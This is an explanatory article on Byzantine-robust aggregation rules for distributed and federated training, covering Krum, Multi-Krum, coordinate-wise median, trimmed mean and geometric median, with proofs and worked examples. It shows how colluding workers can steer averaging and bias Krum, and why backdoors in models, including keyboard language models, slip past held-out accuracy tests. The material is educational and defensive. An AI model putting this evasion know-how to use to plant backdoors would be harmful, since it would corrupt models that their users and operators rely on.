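# Byzantine-robust aggregation in distributed learning: Krum and related rules, and why they do not stop backdoors

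## Distributed training, Byzantine workers and two kinds of poisoning

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many machines when some may send false results. In ordinary distributed training, a central server averages the machines' results. A Byzantine-robust method replaces the average with another function, so that a minority of false results cannot stop the training or ruin the model's accuracy. Krum, published in 2017, is the best-known early example and keeps only the result closest to its neighbours. These methods have mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees concern the model's overall performance. An attacker can instead try to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker chooses and leaves it working well otherwise. Attackers have planted backdoors in models trained with rules that withstand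 cruder sabotage.

### One round of training

A neural network computes its answers using a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on a set of data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small random sample of the data. The estimate takes far less computation and is still right on average.

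Large models need more computation than one machine can supply, so engineers split the gradient computation across many. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which one server and n workers proceed together in rounds of three steps each.

1. The server sends the current parameters x, a vector of d numbers, to every worker.
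2. Each worker i draws a sample from its data, computes a gradient estimate Vᵢ at x and sends it back.
3. The server combines the n vectors with an aggregation rule F and takes a step: new x = x − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where γ is the step size.

The vector that a worker sends is called its update. In most systems F is the plain average, which is sensible when workers are honest because their estimates scatter around the true gradient and the errors partly cancel. The honest spread is the variance or standard deviation of the honest updates around their own mean. A worker can reduce its contribution to this spread by drawing a larger sample, since the standard deviation of its estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

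### Federated learning

In a data centre, the operator owns all the data and can distribute them among the workers at random. What people type and photograph on their phones is private, and there is too much of it to upload. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed leaving the data on the devices and called the method federated learning. The workers are now usually called clients. At the start of each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of them. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data for several passes, and the server averages the resulting models, weighting each client by its number of training examples.

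This procedure, called federated averaging, includes the plain version as a special case, because a client that takes exactly one gradient step on all its data in effect sends a gradient. The extra local steps reduce communication, which is the main constraint when a phone uploads at 1 megabyte per second or less. In their experiments, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with one step per round. In this setting, an update is the change that local training makes to the model. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) name Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank as systems that use federated learning.

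Private data also differ from one client to the next. If every client draws from the same distribution, the data are homogeneous, and honest clients' gradients differ only because of sampling. If the distributions differ, the data are heterogeneous, and honest gradients differ even when each client uses all its data and there is no sampling error. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure this disagreement as the average squared distance between each honest client's full gradient and the mean of those gradients, and assume that it never exceeds a constant G². They also point out that a server cannot easily tell whether an update far from the rest came from a saboteur or from an honest client with unusual data.

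The 2016 proposal listed corrupted updates among the practical problems it did not address. They have become harder to ignore as participation has opened up. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter language model over the ordinary internet, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments), with participants who could join without permission. Each participant took 30 local steps per round and sent a compressed update, and the system averaged the updates it accepted. A validator scored updates by how much they lowered the loss on small batches of data, and the system rescaled them relative to their median length so that no single large update could dominate. These precautions deal with useless and oversized updates. Without any precautions, one participant can take over the average.

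### Why one worker can control an average

Blanchard and colleagues prove this as a lemma about every rule that is a linear combination of the updates, F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, with fixed non-zero weights λ. The plain average is the case in which every weight is 1/n. Let U be any vector whatever. If worker n sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ,

then the other terms cancel and F = U. That is the whole proof.

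Suppose there are five workers and a model with two parameters. Four honest workers send (1.0, 2.0), (0.8, 2.2), (1.2, 1.9) and (1.0, 1.9), which sum to (4, 8) and average to (1, 2). An attacker controls the fifth worker and wants the server's step to increase the loss, so it aims for an average of (−1, −2). It sends 5 · (−1, −2) − (4, 8) = (−9, −18). The five vectors now sum to (−5, −10) and average to (−1, −2).

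Changing the weights does not help, because the attacker can divide its vector by its own weight. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but the server would first have to know which worker is the attacker. A server could notice the false vector by its length, which is nine times that of the honest mean in the example and 2n − 1 times for the same reversal with n workers. If the server capped the length of every update, it would no longer be computing a linear combination, and the lemma would not apply.

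The target U can also be non-destructive, such as the step from the current model to one the attacker has trained in private. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) use almost exactly this algebra in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* to insert an accurate model that carries a backdoor.

### The Byzantine threat model

The term "Byzantine" comes from the study of reliable computer systems. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019), an overview, dates the threat model to 1982, when it dealt with components that might malfunction in arbitrary ways. The model covers stalled processes, software bugs, corrupt data and machines under an attacker's control. Blanchard and colleagues formalize it for distributed training by assuming that the server is reliable and that at most f of the n workers are Byzantine. The designer chooses f in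 advance, but the server does not know which workers are Byzantine. A Byzantine worker can send any vector, knows the aggregation rule and every other worker's update, and can coordinate with other Byzantine workers.

No method can succeed under this model once f reaches n/2, because the false updates can then look like those of an honest group with different data. When f is below n/2, the aim is to minimise the average loss of the honest workers. Finding that minimum cannot be guaranteed for neural networks, so Allouah and colleagues aim instead for a point where the gradient of the average loss is close to zero.

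Few real attackers have such powers. In federated learning, a malicious client receives the current model from the server for training, but it does not ordinarily see the other clients' updates. The worst-case assumption is still useful. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, observes that an attacker who can only tamper with a client's training data (data poisoning) thereby changes that client's update, so a defence against arbitrary updates also covers this weaker attacker. Attackers can also sometimes estimate the information they lack. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) notes that when all workers draw from one distribution, an attacker can infer the mean and spread of the honest updates from those of the workers it controls.

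The size of f is more open to dispute. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that papers routinely assume the attacker controls a quarter of the clients, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard app with about a billion installations. They found that when one client in 10,000 was compromised and free to manipulate its updates, plain averaging still trained a classifier to 82.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 86.6% without an attack. On a set of handwritten characters, accuracy fell further, from 83.4% to 73.4%.

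This is consistent with the lemma, which concerns a round in which the Byzantine worker takes part. If a server samples 100 clients a round and one in 10,000 is compromised, about one round in a hundred includes an attacker, and honest clients can repair the damage in the rounds between. The objection is strongest for services with very many users, and weaker for a training run that a few well-equipped strangers can join. It also applies only to attacks on overall accuracy, the kind Shejwalkar and colleagues set out to study.

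### What the attacker wants

The threat model specifies what Byzantine workers can do, but not their goal. In untargeted poisoning, attackers try to make the model worse in general or keep training from converging. For example, they might make an image classifier unreliable on every kind of picture, or make a keyboard suggest nonsense to everyone.

Targeted misclassification is a narrower attack, in which the attacker wants the model to give wrong answers on particular inputs and behave as before on the rest. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), the attacker aims to make the finished model misclassify a chosen set of inputs with high confidence. The set may contain only one image.

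A backdoor makes a model give a wrong answer to inputs that contain a trigger, a pattern or feature that can appear in any number of inputs, including ones created after the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels cars with racing stripes as birds but recognises other cars correctly. Their text example is a keyboard model that completes "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" and otherwise predicts words as it should. These triggers occur naturally, so the attacker does not have to alter the input. Other backdoors respond to an artificial mark that someone has to add to the image, such as a small square of pixels in one corner.

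Usage of "targeted" varies. Many authors apply it to any attack that leaves overall accuracy intact, including backdoors, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats "targeted" and "backdoor" as equivalent. The same survey describes targeted and untargeted goals as lying on a continuum. An attack aimed at a feature that appears in every test input is, in effect, untargeted.

Researchers also disagree about which of the attacker's goals is more worrying. *XFED* (2026), a paper on attacks against robust aggregation, ranks untargeted poisoning as the more severe threat because it can cripple the model entirely. Baruch and colleagues find the same attack "not very interesting" because the attacker gains nothing from it later, and the server is aware of it and can react. The disagreement depends largely on whether the server does notice the attack.

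### Two measures, and the test that misses a backdoor

A successful backdoor has to meet two conditions, which experimenters measure separately. Main-task accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs, should stay where it would have been without the attack. Attack success rate is the share of backdoor inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of backdoors planted by several clients together, gives the now usual definition for image triggers. It is the fraction of test images whose true label is not the target label y\* that the model classifies as y\* after the trigger is added.

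Without the restriction to other labels, a failed attack can seem partly successful. A pixel-pattern attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried failed completely but still scored 10% on their backdoor measure, because the target label was "bird" and a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10 are birds.

An experimenter cannot stamp a naturally occurring trigger onto arbitrary pictures and has to find images that already contain it. For each of their car backdoors, Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back three images and tested on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them, so each backdoor accuracy figure rests on only three original images. After a single malicious client took part in one round, accuracy on the backdoor inputs rose to almost 100%, and accuracy on the main task did not fall.

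In the protocol that Baruch and colleagues describe, the server tests the new model on a held-out set after every round and ultimately keeps the parameters with the best score. Untargeted poisoning is meant to lower that score. When it succeeds, the operator sees the drop and can exclude groups of workers in turn to find out which ones caused it. A backdoor barely changes the score. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and only 21 images of cars with racing stripes. In a test set with the same proportion, a model that misclassified every striped car would lose about 0.04 of a percentage point in accuracy. If the trigger is an artificial pixel pattern, the loss can be zero because no test image contains the pattern. The server could detect the backdoor by measuring its attack success rate, but only if it knew the trigger.

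The test can also miss untargeted poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues warn that such an attack can go undetected for a long time. In one of their results, tampering with the training data of one client in a thousand lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, a drop that an operator with no clean run for comparison could attribute to chance. But an untargeted attack with so small an effect does little damage, while a backdoor can work every time its trigger appears without changing the test score.

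Krum and the rules that followed it were designed to counter untargeted poisoning, by keeping f Byzantine workers from preventing convergence or making the model useless. An attacker planting a backdoor wants training to converge and the finished model to be good enough for people to use. How well a rule designed against untargeted poisoning works against backdoors depends on how it decides which updates to trust.

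## How Krum and Multi-Krum choose an update

A server that cannot trust the average of the vectors it receives could instead keep the most central one, which is the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues consider this rule before introducing Krum and show that it tolerates one Byzantine worker but not two.

An identity explains why. Write V̄ for the average of all n vectors and ‖·‖ for the length of a vector. For any candidate u,

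Σᵢ ‖u − Vᵢ‖² = Σᵢ ‖Vᵢ − V̄‖² + n‖u − V̄‖².

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so the rule always picks the vector nearest to the average. Byzantine workers can move the average wherever they like by having all but one of them send distant vectors. The last one sends exactly that average, so the rule picks its vector.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, so that each gradient is one number, and n = 7 workers train it, of which f = 2 are Byzantine. The honest workers send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.02. The attackers want the server to step the wrong way, so one sends −11.1 and the other sends −1, which makes the average of all seven numbers −1. The summed squared distance from −1 to the other numbers is 122.68, and the lowest total for an honest worker is 142.91, for 0.7, so the server adopts −1. The worker that sent −11.1 has by far the largest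 total, but it only had to move the average to its partner's value.

One remedy is to look for agreement within a majority. The server could examine every subset of n − f vectors and keep the one with the smallest diameter, which is the distance between its two farthest members. This copes better with distant vectors, but the number of subsets grows exponentially and exceeds 10²⁰ with 100 workers and f = 20. Krum also disregards distant vectors, but it does so separately for each candidate and does not have to search through subsets.

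### Krum's score

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, works as follows.

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For each vector Vᵢ, it finds the n − f − 2 other vectors nearest to Vᵢ and adds up their squared distances from Vᵢ. The sum is the score of Vᵢ.
3. It outputs the vector with the lowest score. If several share the lowest score, it takes the one from the worker with the smallest identification number.

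A vector's score counts its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours among the other n − 1 vectors, so it leaves out the f + 1 farthest. Only f workers are Byzantine, so at least one of the vectors left out is honest, and the proof of Krum's guarantee uses that honest vector. If the score counted n − f − 1 neighbours instead, it would leave out only f vectors, all of which might be Byzantine.

The rule also requires n > 2f + 2. Each vector then has at least f + 1 neighbours, which cannot all be Byzantine, so every score includes the distance to at least one honest vector. With f = 2, n must be at least 7, as in the example. With 100 workers, f can be at most 48. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the condition could be relaxed. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, need only n > 2f for their analysis. However, they count the n − f nearest points including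 the vector itself, which is one more neighbour than the 2017 rule uses.

Comparing pairs of updates takes most of the computing time. There are about n²/2 pairs, each distance involves all d coordinates, and the server then has to sort n lists of distances, so the total time is O(n²(d + log n)). With 100 workers and a million parameters, the server computes about 5 billion coordinate differences, while plain averaging takes about 100 million additions. But the time grows only linearly with d, and aggregation is just one part of a training round. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, in *AGGREGATHOR* (2019), added Multi-Krum to TensorFlow and measured an overhead of 19%. Their code also handles vectors with infinite or undefined entries, which a malicious worker can send.

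Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, still includes Krum. Its *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* scores each client by its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, as the 2017 rule did. It compares the clients' whole models rather than their updates. This gives the same scores, because all clients in a round start from the same model, and subtracting that model from each result does not change the distances between them.

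### Distant vectors lose and near ones can win

In the example n − f − 2 = 3, so each score is a sum of three squared distances. Suppose first that both Byzantine workers send −10, and then that both send 0.8. The scores are:

| Vector | Score when both attackers send −10 | Score when both attackers send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 (honest) | **0.09** | 0.03 |
| 1.0 (honest) | 0.11 | 0.06 |
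| 1.1 (honest) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 (honest) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each Byzantine vector | 233.30 | **0.02** |

When both attackers send −10, the plain average is −2.13, which has the wrong sign and twice the magnitude of the honest mean. Krum outputs 0.9, whose three nearest neighbours are 1.0, 0.7 and 1.1, at squared distances of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04. The two copies of −10 are at distance zero from each other, but each one's score counts three neighbours, so it also includes two honest vectors more than ten units away. Krum would still output 0.9 if the attackers sent −1,000.

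When both attackers send 0.8, Krum outputs 0.8. Each copy scores 0.02, because the other copy adds zero and 0.7 and 0.9 each add 0.01. The best honest vector, 0.9, has neighbours at 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0 and scores 0.03. The attackers get the lowest score because their vectors are identical. If one sent 0.8 and the other −10, then 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 would all score 0.06, and Krum would break the tie by identification number. Colluding workers can always send identical vectors, while honest workers that draw separate random samples almost never will.

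An attacker can also influence the outcome without having its own vector selected. If both Byzantine workers send 0.6, Krum outputs 0.7, with a score of 0.06. The value 0.7 is the lowest of the five honest vectors, and Krum selects it only because the two Byzantine vectors are close to it. Counting how often Krum selects a Byzantine worker would miss this attack.

The harm in any of these rounds is small, because a step of 0.7 or 0.8 still reduces the loss, only more slowly than a step of 1.02 would. Krum limits how far the attackers can move the output, and the limit depends on how widely the honest vectors are scattered. If the honest vectors had all been between 0.99 and 1.01, Krum would not have chosen either of the two copies of 0.8.

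Krum accepts or rejects each vector as a whole, which can be a disadvantage when the faults are not confined to a few workers. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) consider corruption that affects different coordinates in different workers' vectors, as might happen if an attacker tampers with network traffic. Every vector may then have at least one bad entry, even if each coordinate is intact in most vectors. They prove that any rule that outputs one of the received vectors fails in this setting, because none of the vectors is clean.

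### Multi-Krum

Krum uses one update per round and discards the rest, including the honest ones. If the errors in m honest updates are independent, averaging the updates divides the variance by m, and Krum gives up this benefit even when nobody is attacking. In the published reviews of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (NIPS 2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, one reviewer objected that without Byzantine workers the method lagged "far behind simple averaging". The reviewer interpreted the results as showing that Krum became worthwhile only when a third of the workers were Byzantine. Another reviewer asked why honest workers drew only three examples at a time. Such small samples make individual updates very noisy, which is worst for a rule that keeps only one.

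Xie and colleagues found a smaller penalty. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with 20 workers and repeated each run ten times. With no attack, Krum was one of the two slowest rules to converge, but the differences were tiny. When 6 of the 20 workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200, training failed with averaging but continued with Krum, though more slowly than with most of the other robust rules.

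In Multi-Krum, the server computes the same scores as in Krum but averages the m vectors with the lowest ones, so it uses many of the updates that Krum discards. As *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) notes, m = 1 gives Krum and m = n gives the plain average, so m sets the balance between caution and efficiency. That paper fixes m at n − f − 2, the largest value for which Damaskinos and colleagues claimed a guarantee. With 100 workers and f = 20, the server averages 78 updates.

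With m = 3 in the seven-worker example, Multi-Krum handles the distant attack better than Krum. The three lowest scorers are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and their average of 1.0 is close to the honest mean of 1.02. In the other attack, the three lowest scorers are the attackers' two copies of 0.8 and the honest 0.9, so the output is 0.83. Averaging reduces the noise in honest updates, but it cannot remove a shift coordinated by the attackers.

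In the original version of Multi-Krum, called m-Krum, the server ran Krum, set the winner aside and repeated this on the remaining vectors until it had m winners. Blanchard and colleagues required n − m > 2f + 2 so that enough vectors would remain, which allows m up to 57 with 100 workers and f = 20. They noted that the repetition multiplies the computing time by m and suggested the single round of scoring that is now usual, but they left the resilience of the single-round version as an open problem.

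In experiments, Multi-Krum has mostly done better than Krum. Xie and colleagues found that Multi-Krum performed just like averaging without an attack and was only slightly slower under the random-vector attack. Bareilles and colleagues cite several comparisons, including those in the original Krum paper, in which Multi-Krum was both more robust and faster than Krum. They also report that practitioners clearly prefer it.

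The choice of m makes a correct estimate of f more important. The reviewer who asked about small samples also criticised an experiment with m = n − f, because a real operator does not know how many workers are malicious. Suppose the server in the example assumes f = 1 when there are two attackers, both sending −10. Each score now counts four neighbours, and Krum outputs 1.0, which is harmless. Multi-Krum with m = n − f = 6 averages six of the seven vectors, including one copy of −10, and outputs −0.82. Overestimating f loses some efficiency, but underestimating it can remove the protection altogether.

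### (α, f)-Byzantine resilience

Blanchard and colleagues wanted a condition on a single round that would be enough to make the whole of training converge. Let the honest vectors be independent draws of a random gradient G whose expectation is the true gradient g. The f Byzantine vectors can be anything, including functions of the honest ones. For an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, an aggregation rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if, whichever workers are Byzantine,

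(i) ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0, and

(ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of the moments E‖G‖^r₁, E‖G‖^r₂ and so on, where the exponents in each product add up to r.

Here E stands for the expected value and ⟨ , ⟩ for the inner product, which is positive when two vectors are less than 90 degrees apart. Condition (i) therefore means that the server's step goes downhill on average, though individual rounds may go uphill. Condition (ii) limits the size of the output relative to the size of honest gradients. Without it, a rule could be right on average and still occasionally take an enormous step that moves the model far off course.

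The definition assumes homogeneous data, which federated learning usually cannot provide.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum satisfies the definition if n > 2f + 2 and the honest gradients are accurate enough. They write the expected squared distance between an honest gradient and g as dσ², so that √d·σ is the honest spread over all d coordinates. The requirement is

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

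where

η(n, f)² = 2 · ( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) ).

By the theorem, Krum's expected output lies inside a ball of radius η√d·σ around the true gradient g. If this radius is smaller than ‖g‖, every vector in the ball points within an angle α < 90° of g, where sin α = η√d·σ / ‖g‖.

### How demanding the condition is

For n = 7 and f = 2, the fraction in the formula is (2 · 3 + 4 · 4) / 1 = 22, so η² = 2 · (5 + 22) = 54 and η ≈ 7.35. The true gradient therefore has to be more than seven times as long as the typical error of an honest worker. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) states the same requirement in terms of variance, which here must be less than 1/54 of the squared length of the gradient.

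The example does not meet this condition. The honest gradients have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and 7.35 · 0.23 is about 1.7, while the gradient is only about 1.02. Samples three times as large would reduce σ just enough to meet the condition, but the guarantee would still be weak because sin α would be about 0.96. The theorem would then ensure only that Krum's expected output is at least 4% of the true gradient.

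If the Byzantine share stays constant, η grows in proportion to n, so adding workers does not relax the requirement. For 100 workers, η is about 21 with f = 10, 36 with f = 20 and 346 with f = 48, the largest number allowed. Plain averaging becomes more accurate with more honest workers, but Krum outputs a single worker's vector regardless of n.

*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) describes a test of whether real training meets such a condition. The test estimates the ratio of variance to gradient norm over the first 100 training steps, for several sample sizes, and compares it with the maximum allowed for Multi-Krum and for one other rule. Raising f lowers this maximum. When the measured ratio exceeds it, the theorem no longer applies and an attacker may be able to defeat the rule.

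Krum can still work when the condition fails. In the example, its output had the correct sign in every attack, although the theorem did not cover the case. The formula for η is also far from tight. With no attackers (f = 0), η is still √(2n), or about 14 for 100 workers. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor would be enough for Krum. Xie and colleagues prove the same kind of resilience for the rule that takes the median of each coordinate separately, with a factor of only √(n − f), which is 2.24 for seven workers and f = 2.

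### Why a selected false vector cannot be far off

The difficult part of the proof concerns rounds in which Krum selects a Byzantine vector B, because B can be anything, whereas an honest vector follows the distribution of G. Krum selects the vector with the lowest score, so B's score is no higher than that of any honest vector, and it is enough to show that honest scores are small.

The score of an honest vector Vᵢ is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. Some of these neighbours are honest, and two independent honest gradients have an expected squared distance of 2dσ². Others may be Byzantine, placed there to distort the score. But the f + 1 vectors left out of the score include at least one honest vector, which is at least as far from Vᵢ as any neighbour is. A Byzantine neighbour therefore adds no more to the score than the squared distance from Vᵢ to that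 honest vector. In the attack with two copies of 0.8, the neighbours of 0.9 are the two copies and 1.0. The vectors left out are 0.7, 1.1 and 1.4, all honest and at least 0.2 away, while the copies are 0.1 away.

The distances between honest vectors therefore limit the score of Vᵢ, and with it the score of B. Since at least n − 2f − 2 of B's neighbours are honest, B must be close to them. Blanchard and colleagues compare this with the median of more than 2f numbers, which always lies between two honest values even if the median comes from a Byzantine worker. Krum extends the idea to vectors, which have no natural order.

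The proof compares the selected vector with the average of its honest neighbours and assumes that the expectation of this average is the true gradient g. This assumption need not hold, because the values of the honest vectors determine which of them are neighbours. Krum's resilience does not depend on this step alone, because Allouah and colleagues later proved that Krum meets a newer criterion, (f, κ)-robustness, and that this criterion implies the older one.

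The proof then adds up a bound for every worker Krum might select. The n − f honest workers account for the first term in η², and the f Byzantine workers account for the fraction. Krum selects only one vector per round, so this sum overstates the error, which is one reason η is so large.

Multi-Krum's guarantee took longer to establish. Damaskinos and colleagues argued in 2019 that averaging up to n − f − 2 of the lowest scorers preserves (α, f)-resilience, since the average of vectors that all lie within a given angle of the gradient also lies within that angle. However, the factor in their theorem divides by m, while the one in their proof divides by n − 2f − 2. Bareilles and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, and it gives upper and lower bounds under the newer criterion.

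### Where training ends up

Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient of the loss converges to zero if aggregation is (α, f)-resilient in every round. They make standard assumptions about the smoothness of the loss and the step sizes, and they also assume that η√d·σ < ‖g‖ at every point training reaches. This inequality normally fails near a minimum, because the gradient shrinks towards zero while the workers' sampling errors generally do not. They therefore interpret the theorem as showing only that training reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", meaning that the gradient's norm is at most η√d·σ. Inside that region, Byzantine workers can bias the server's choice because the noise in the honest gradients disguises their proposals.

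The noise also gives Byzantine workers more room to deviate in a large model than in the one-parameter example. The spread of the honest vectors, √d·σ, combines small errors in all d coordinates, but a Byzantine worker can match those vectors in nearly every coordinate and put its whole deviation into one. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) showed in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that an attacker can use this freedom to steer training towards a poor model while it still converges.

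## Median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Bulyan

Krum scores each update as a whole and outputs one of them. Statisticians have older ways to summarise data that contain gross errors, and several groups adapted these to distributed training in 2017 and 2018. Each rule combines n vectors of d numbers into one. The rules differ in how they define the middle of the vectors, and so in how an attacker can exploit them.

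### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

The simplest approach handles each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two such rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values it has received for each parameter and keeps the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it discards the b largest and b smallest values for each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2b.

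In the example with seven workers, the honest ones send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. If both Byzantine workers send −10, the sorted list is −10, −10, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, and the median is 0.9. Trimming two values at each end leaves 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.867. Both results are a little below the honest mean of 1.02. The trimmed mean is lower because trimming also removes the honest values 1.1 and 1.4.

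The attackers would gain nothing by sending more extreme values. Two false values can move the median by only one place in the honest order, so it stays between 0.9 and 1.1 whatever they send, and the trimmed mean stays between 0.867 and 1.167. Krum is easier to move in this example, because two attackers who sent 0.6 made it output 0.7.

Both rules work as long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, so they can tolerate 49 out of 100. The operator must also set b to at least f for the trimmed mean, but doesn't need to estimate f for the median. Xie and colleagues proposed a compromise called "mean around median", in which the server averages the n − f values closest to the median in each coordinate. In the example, these are the five honest values, and their average is exactly 1.02.

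A rule that handles each coordinate separately may produce an output that does not resemble any worker's update. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), and the model does not change in that round.

### How the error shrinks with more data

The analysis of Krum assumes that workers draw fresh samples in every round. Yin and colleagues instead consider n workers that each hold a fixed set of s examples, all drawn from one distribution, and ask how far the trained model ends up from the best possible one. For a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl and has a single minimum, they prove that the error is at most of the order of

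- (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) for the trimmed mean, and
- (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s for the median.

These rates omit constants, logarithms and the dependence on d. The term 1/√(ns) is the error of a model trained on all ns examples with no attack. The term (f/n)/√s is the error added by Byzantine workers. A single worker's gradient has an error of about 1/√s, and the attackers can bias the result by a fraction f/n of that. Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid these two terms. The median has the extra term 1/s because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. The skew shrinks as each worker averages over more examples.

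With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and 100 examples each, all three terms equal 0.01. With 4 examples each, the first two are 0.05 and the median's extra term is 0.25, so the trimmed mean should do much better. The proof for the median makes weaker assumptions, requiring gradients with bounded variance and skewness, while the proof for the trimmed mean requires every coordinate to have thin tails.

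Both rules become more accurate with more honest workers, which improves on Krum's guarantee, but their dependence on d is less favourable. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that if the honest gradients are assumed only to have bounded covariance, both rules can have an error √d times larger than the best achievable. Attackers can shift every coordinate slightly, and over a million coordinates these shifts can add up to a large error.

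Yin and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The Byzantine workers reversed their labels, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8, and computed gradients from the mislabelled images. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model and attackers | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 workers | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
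| Convolutional network, 1 of 10 workers | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |

For logistic regression, both rules recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. For the network, accuracy with the median remained about 7 points below the result without an attack. The attackers did not adapt to the rule, so the experiment is better evidence of robustness to corrupt data than to a determined adversary.

### Geometric median

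The geometric median of n vectors is the point y with the smallest sum of distances ‖y − V₁‖ + … + ‖y − Vₙ‖. In one dimension it is the ordinary median, which is 0.9 in the example. It resists distant vectors, unlike the central-vector rule based on squared distances that Blanchard and colleagues rejected.

To see why they differ, suppose every vector pulls y towards itself. With squared distances, the pull grows with distance, so one very distant vector can outweigh all the others. With plain distances, every vector pulls with strength 1 at any distance, and the geometric median is the point where the pulls cancel. The f Byzantine vectors can pull with a total strength of at most f.

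This gives a bound in a few lines. Let all honest vectors lie within a distance r of some centre, and let y be at a distance D > r from it. Seen from y, each honest vector lies within an angle of arcsin(r/D) of the direction to the centre, so the honest pulls towards the centre add up to at least (n − f)√(1 − r²/D²). For the pulls to cancel, this sum cannot exceed f, and therefore

D ≤ r · (n − f) / √(n(n − 2f)).

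For n = 7 and f = 2, the factor is 1.09, so the geometric median can lie only slightly outside the honest ball. For n = 100, the factor is 1.03 with f = 20 and 3.6 with f = 49. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) uses a cruder factor, 2(n − f)/(n − 2f), in a lemma that also covers approximate geometric medians.

The bound depends on r, the distance of the farthest honest vector, and r does not shrink when more workers join. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the workers into k equal groups, average the gradients within each group and take the geometric median of the k averages. One attacker can corrupt its group's average, so k must be somewhat larger than 2f. With 100 workers and f = 10 attackers, the server could form 25 groups of four. At least 15 of the averages would then come only from honest workers, each with half the typical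 error of a single worker's gradient. With 20 groups, ten attackers in ten different groups would corrupt half the averages, and the guarantee would fail.

For strongly convex losses, Chen and colleagues prove that the error falls to the order of √(df/N), where N is the total number of examples. This is √f times the error without attackers, and they suspect that a better algorithm or proof could reduce the factor. The error grows with the square root of the Byzantine share, √(f/n), while the error rates of Yin and colleagues grow with f/n. When a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, √(f/n) is about 0.32 and f/n is 0.1.

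For losses that are not strongly convex, such as those of neural networks, Xie and colleagues proved that the geometric median without groups is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, again provided that the gradient is long enough compared with the honest spread. The required ratio is 7.45 for n = 7 and f = 2, compared with 7.35 for Krum and 2.24 for the coordinate-wise median. Despite this high ratio, the geometric median performed as well as averaging in their experiments when nobody attacked, and almost as well when 6 of 20 workers sent random vectors.

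### Computing the geometric median in federated learning

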